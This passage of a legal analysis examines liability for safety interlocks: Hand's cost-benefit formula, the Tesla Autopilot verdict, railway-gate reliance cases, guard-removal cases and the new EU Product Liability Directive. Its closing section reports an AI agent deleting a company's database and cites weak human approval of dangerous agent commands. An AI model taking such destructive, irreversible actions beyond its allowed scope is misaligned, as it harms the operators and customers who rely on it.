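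Hand later put the comparison of cost and danger into algebra. The Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours without an excuse. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Hand wrote that an owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

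B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. Suppose an interlock costs 5,000 a year, and without it there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of a loss of 10 million. The expected loss is 20,000 a year, four times the cost, so leaving the interlock out is careless. The result can change once the interlock's effects are counted more fully.

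| Circumstances | Yearly burden | Yearly loss prevented | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interlock prevents every such accident | 5,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Another control already prevents 80% of them | 5,000 | 4,000 | No |
| False blocks cost a further 18,000 a year | 23,000 | 20,000 | No |

The court held only that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. Nobody put figures into the formula, and Hand wrote two years later that its quantities could seldom be measured. American judges usually tell juries only to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

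The formula is still useful to an operator deciding what to fit, but a written calculation can count against the operator in court. In experiments published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

### Where Tesla let Autopilot run

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. It would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

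The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out the evidence in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on this road. Tesla therefore relied on a written rule where it might have built an interlock. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and the victims' expert, Alan Moore, stated that Tesla had the technology to do so.

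Tesla had an interlock against inattention, but drivers could easily reset it. A driver who ignored repeated warnings received a "strikeout" and lost the use of Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On his last trip he had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had admitted that watching the road was his job. The victims' experts conceded that a road restriction would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Judge Beth Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. A jury could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent and that he would otherwise have paid more attention. She allowed the claims about design and warnings to go to trial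 and dismissed two others.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted both main criticisms of the design, which were the lack of a road restriction and the weak checks on driver attention. It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because a driver suing Tesla with the same split of blame would have recovered nothing in most states.

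Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages. On the figures above, the reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million.

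In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims had criticised the lack of a road restriction, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that none of these was customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers did not expect them.

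Hand rejected custom as a defence in 1932. Florida law does judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, but since 2017 Cadillac had sold Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped divided highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. The business groups have a better case on braking, since reacting to objects beside the road would cause more false braking. The verdict is also weak on causation, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was looking at the floor.

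### When people relied on an interlock that failed

People stop checking what a working interlock checks for them, so they may be in more danger when it fails than if it had never existed. Courts worked out the legal consequences in cases about railway crossings. The *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* (Irish Statute Book) requires railways to keep gates closed across a public carriage road except while traffic is crossing the line. In *North Eastern Railway v Wanless* (1874), a train hit someone who had gone through gates that should have been shut. The House of Lords held that the open gates amounted to a notice that it was safe to cross, so a jury could find the railway negligent even though a more careful person might have seen the train. An Indian court reasoned the same way about a carriage hit at an open crossing in *Bengal Provincial Railway Co* (Legitquest).

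An open gate does not always mean that it is safe to cross. In the Court of Session's *Hendrie and Others v. Caledonian Railway Company* (1909), a train killed a Scottish miner on a dark, foggy night after he had walked through a small pedestrian gate. His widow argued that the open gate had led him to believe it was safe to cross. But the railway never locked that gate, even when a train was coming, and no statute required it to. The judges dismissed the claim.

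In *Mercer v South Eastern and Chatham Railway Companies’ Managing Committee* (1922), the railway normally locked its gate when trains were passing, and the injured man knew this. One day the gate was unlocked and a train hit him. The court held the railway liable because the unlocked gate was misleading to someone who knew of the practice. The person in charge of a gate can also be criminally liable for failing to close it. In *Rex v Pittwood* (1902), a gatekeeper who left a crossing gate open was guilty of manslaughter after a train killed a man in a hay cart.

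American lawyers have a general version of this principle in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. It concerns somebody who undertakes a service for another person, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect a third person. If they perform it without reasonable care and the third person suffers physical harm, they can be liable in any of three situations:

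- their carelessness increased the risk
- they had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the victim
- the harm happened because the other person or the victim relied on them

Suppose a contractor agrees to test a factory's guard switches but skips half of them, and a worker loses a finger when an untested switch fails. The worker has no contract with the contractor, but may still have a claim if the factory cancelled its own tests because it relied on the contractor's.

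The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a safety device in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). A tug ran aground after a lighthouse lamp went out. The court held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the lamp working, discover a failure, and repair it or warn people.

Fitting an interlock can therefore create a limited duty. The firm must take reasonable care of the interlock, but it does not have to guarantee that it will never fail or extend it to other dangers. In *Sandhar v Department of Transport* (2004), the English Court of Appeal rejected a widow's claim after her husband's car skidded on frost, because the highway authority had not assumed a general responsibility to all road users for keeping the road free of frost. A firm can usually also withdraw a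 voluntary safeguard if it gives clear notice and leaves people no worse off than before.

Manufacturers still worry that this discourages safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the Tesla verdict penalises a company for providing one safety technology but not others. Suppose a machine will injure ten people over its life, at a cost of £100,000 each, and an interlock would prevent nine of the injuries. If courts held firms liable for every interlock that failed but never for leaving one out, the firm would pay £100,000 for the remaining injury if it fitted the interlock and nothing if it didn't. It would save money by leaving the interlock out, even though nine more people would be injured.

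Hand's rule largely removes that incentive. If leaving the interlock out is careless, the firm pays £1 million without it and at most £100,000 with it, or possibly nothing if the firm tested it properly. The worry is most realistic for new safeguards that no court would yet require. For those, a firm can best protect itself by describing accurately what the safeguard does, because people then have less reason to rely on it for anything else.

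### When somebody switched it off

After an accident with a disabled guard, the injured worker's lawyer usually starts with the manufacturer. The manufacturer blames the employer, and the employer blames the worker. American workers generally receive fixed benefits from workers' compensation insurance and cannot sue their own employer for negligence. The worker may therefore be unable to sue the employer for removing the guard, but can still sue the manufacturer that fitted it.

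In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had bought a moulding machine that would run only with its safety gate closed. The company cut a hole in the gate so that it could mould beads onto a continuous cord. A worker's hand went through the hole, and a jury put 40% of the blame on the manufacturer. New York's highest court reversed, holding that a manufacturer who sells a safe machine is not responsible for the design once a customer has destroyed a key safety feature, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change.

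The rule gives manufacturers little reason to study why people defeat their guards, although ISO's guard standard now calls for such study. New York's courts have narrowed the rule in two ways. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the manufacturer of a forklift truck had made its overhead guard removable for some jobs. The court let the claim go to a jury, which could find that the manufacturer had deliberately made the truck for use without its guard. An easily removed guard therefore carries more legal risk if the manufacturer intended users to remove it.

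The second limit is that a manufacturer may have to warn about removing a guard even where it is not liable for the design, as the same court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had worked at a grocery store for a week, lost his hand in a meat grinder in 1993. The store had removed the guard, and nothing on the machine warned against using it without one. The manufacturer, Hobart, had known that customers removed these guards and had begun putting warnings on new grinders a year after it sold this one.

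The jury assigned 5% of the companies' blame to Hobart and 95% to the store. A second jury found Liriano one third responsible, which left about 3% of the total with Hobart, 63% with the store and 33% with Liriano. A third seems a lot for a teenager in his first week, using a machine as he found it. In *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry* (1979), New Jersey's highest court held that a worker's carelessness is no defence when a defective factory machine injures him at his assigned task, because he has little choice about using it. Other states also depart from *Robinson* and ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration and cheaply prevented it.

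Software suppliers face similar questions when customers disable a gate. A switch marked "skip all permission checks" resembles the removable forklift guard, because the supplier designed the product to run without its protection. Rewriting the program to remove the gate is more like cutting a hole in the guard.

### What the parties can prove

Safety devices often produce evidence against the companies responsible for them. Tesla had a record of each of McGee's strikeouts, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that the company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Logs of warnings and near misses can show that a firm knew of a danger and how often it arose. If nobody acted on those logs before an accident, they can be evidence of recklessness.

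Destroying the records can hurt a firm's defence. Marquette University Law School mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Under the US federal rules of procedure, if a party destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party. A firm without logs also loses evidence that could have cleared it by showing that the interlock worked or that the user overrode it.

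Firms often argue that they complied with a technical standard. In most American courts this helps but does not settle liability, because a standard may be out of date or may not cover the danger. Breaking a mandatory safety rule, however, usually makes the product defective if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Compliance can carry more weight against punitive damages. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, partly because the features met all industry and regulatory standards. Bloom declined to follow that decision in the Benavides case, where she had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that other manufacturers had avoided it.

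Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. Otherwise a firm might leave a danger in place to avoid creating evidence against itself. Under this rule, a claimant could not use a decision like Citigroup's to add a hard block after a disastrous order to prove that the firm had been careless before. The claimant may still mention the repair for other reasons, for example if the firm insists that a block was impossible. The rule covers only changes made after the injury in question, so Liriano's lawyers could use Hobart's warnings, which came decades before his accident.

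### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Victims in the European Union will soon find it easier to claim compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 directive, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Like the old directive, it does not require proof of fault, but it expressly treats software as a product, however it is supplied. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

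A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, security against attack and any ability to keep learning after sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. So if an interlock such as a light curtain fails to stop a press, the failure itself counts towards a finding of defect, whatever caused it.

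Manufacturers also stay responsible for updates within their control, including any they failed to supply that the product needed to stay safe. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. An operator that retrains a safety camera might therefore take on the manufacturer's liability, as it might under the Machinery Regulation.

Victims of complex software often cannot see how it works. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

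- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

The court must also presume a defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely, but proving it remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. For example, if a robot's protective stop fails and the robot crushes someone's hand, the claimant need not find the faulty line of code, but the manufacturer can answer with logs showing that somebody had disconnected the sensor.

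The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses. A contract cannot exclude liability to a victim under the directive. A manufacturer can reduce what it owes if the victim was careless, but not on the ground that a third party also contributed to the harm.

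Each member state must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government put forward a bill in late 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. If a state is late, a victim there generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. For a while, the rights of two people hurt by the same software could therefore depend on where they live. National law will also continue to govern most claims based on fault, because the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

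### Who pays for an AI agent's irreversible error

An AI agent has no legal personality or money, so somebody else has to pay for its mistakes. If it deletes its operator's own data, as in the PocketOS case, the operator bears the loss first and then looks for someone to sue. American courts generally do not let a business recover purely financial losses under product liability law, and the new EU directive excludes them too. The outcome of most of these disputes therefore depends on the operator's contract with the supplier.

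Software contracts commonly exclude lost data and profits and cap the supplier's total liability at the past year's fees. A firm that pays $200 a month under such a contract could recover at most $2,400 of a $1 million loss. Courts usually enforce these terms between businesses, though English law subjects many standard terms to a test of reasonableness. A large customer may negotiate a higher cap or an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover claims by others. The operator's customers are not parties to that contract and can claim against the operator under their own, so a small operator may face unlimited claims but recover only a capped amount from the supplier.

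Companies have already had to honour what their software told or promised people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, and Singapore's highest court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach fits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much less useful when a language model chooses the actions.

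Neither case involved an AI agent that chose to delete data or send money, and no court appears to have decided who pays when one does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an older statute that nearly every American state has adopted, does give operators a reason to add a confirmation step. Under the Act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system may be able to cancel the transaction if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. To cancel, the person must report the mistake promptly and return anything received. The Act is less clear about a mistake by the person's own agent.

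Negligence law normally holds people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, so legal scholars disagree about whether it can cope with AI's mistakes. Andrew Selbst, in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), argues that users often cannot predict or recognise an AI system's individual errors, so victims may go uncompensated. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) would judge those who make and use AI by objective standards of care, regardless of what the program intended, much as the law holds an employer responsible for risky workers. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

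Much of the disagreement depends on how precisely someone must foresee the harm. Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact sequence of events. Anyone can predict that an agent able to delete data will sometimes delete the wrong data, even if few operators could have predicted exactly how the PocketOS agent came to delete the company's database. Each published incident also makes it harder to call the next one unforeseeable. Selbst's concern is more serious for a doctor or clerk who must judge AI recommendations one at a time and cannot tell which are wrong.

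The person who approved the action is convenient to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" (2019), because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. But the approver may have been the last person able to prevent the harm, and approval means little if nobody answers for giving it. RaDonda Vaught's conviction shows that a jury may hold such a person criminally liable.

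An operator that relies on approval prompts has to explain why they were a reasonable precaution. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a command would otherwise cause an expected loss of 20,000 a year, prompts that worked at that rate would reduce the loss to about 17,300. A further interlock costing 5,000 would still be worth fitting if it prevented a third of the remaining loss. An operator that knew these figures would struggle to blame only the person who approved the command.

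When an employee approves an action that harms outsiders, the employer usually has to compensate them, so blaming the employee affects the employee's job more than the victims' compensation. Consumers who approve their own agent's actions are more at risk of losing compensation themselves. If a jury in a negligence case put 60% of the blame on a customer for clicking "approve", the customer would recover nothing in most American states, even if few people would have noticed the error.
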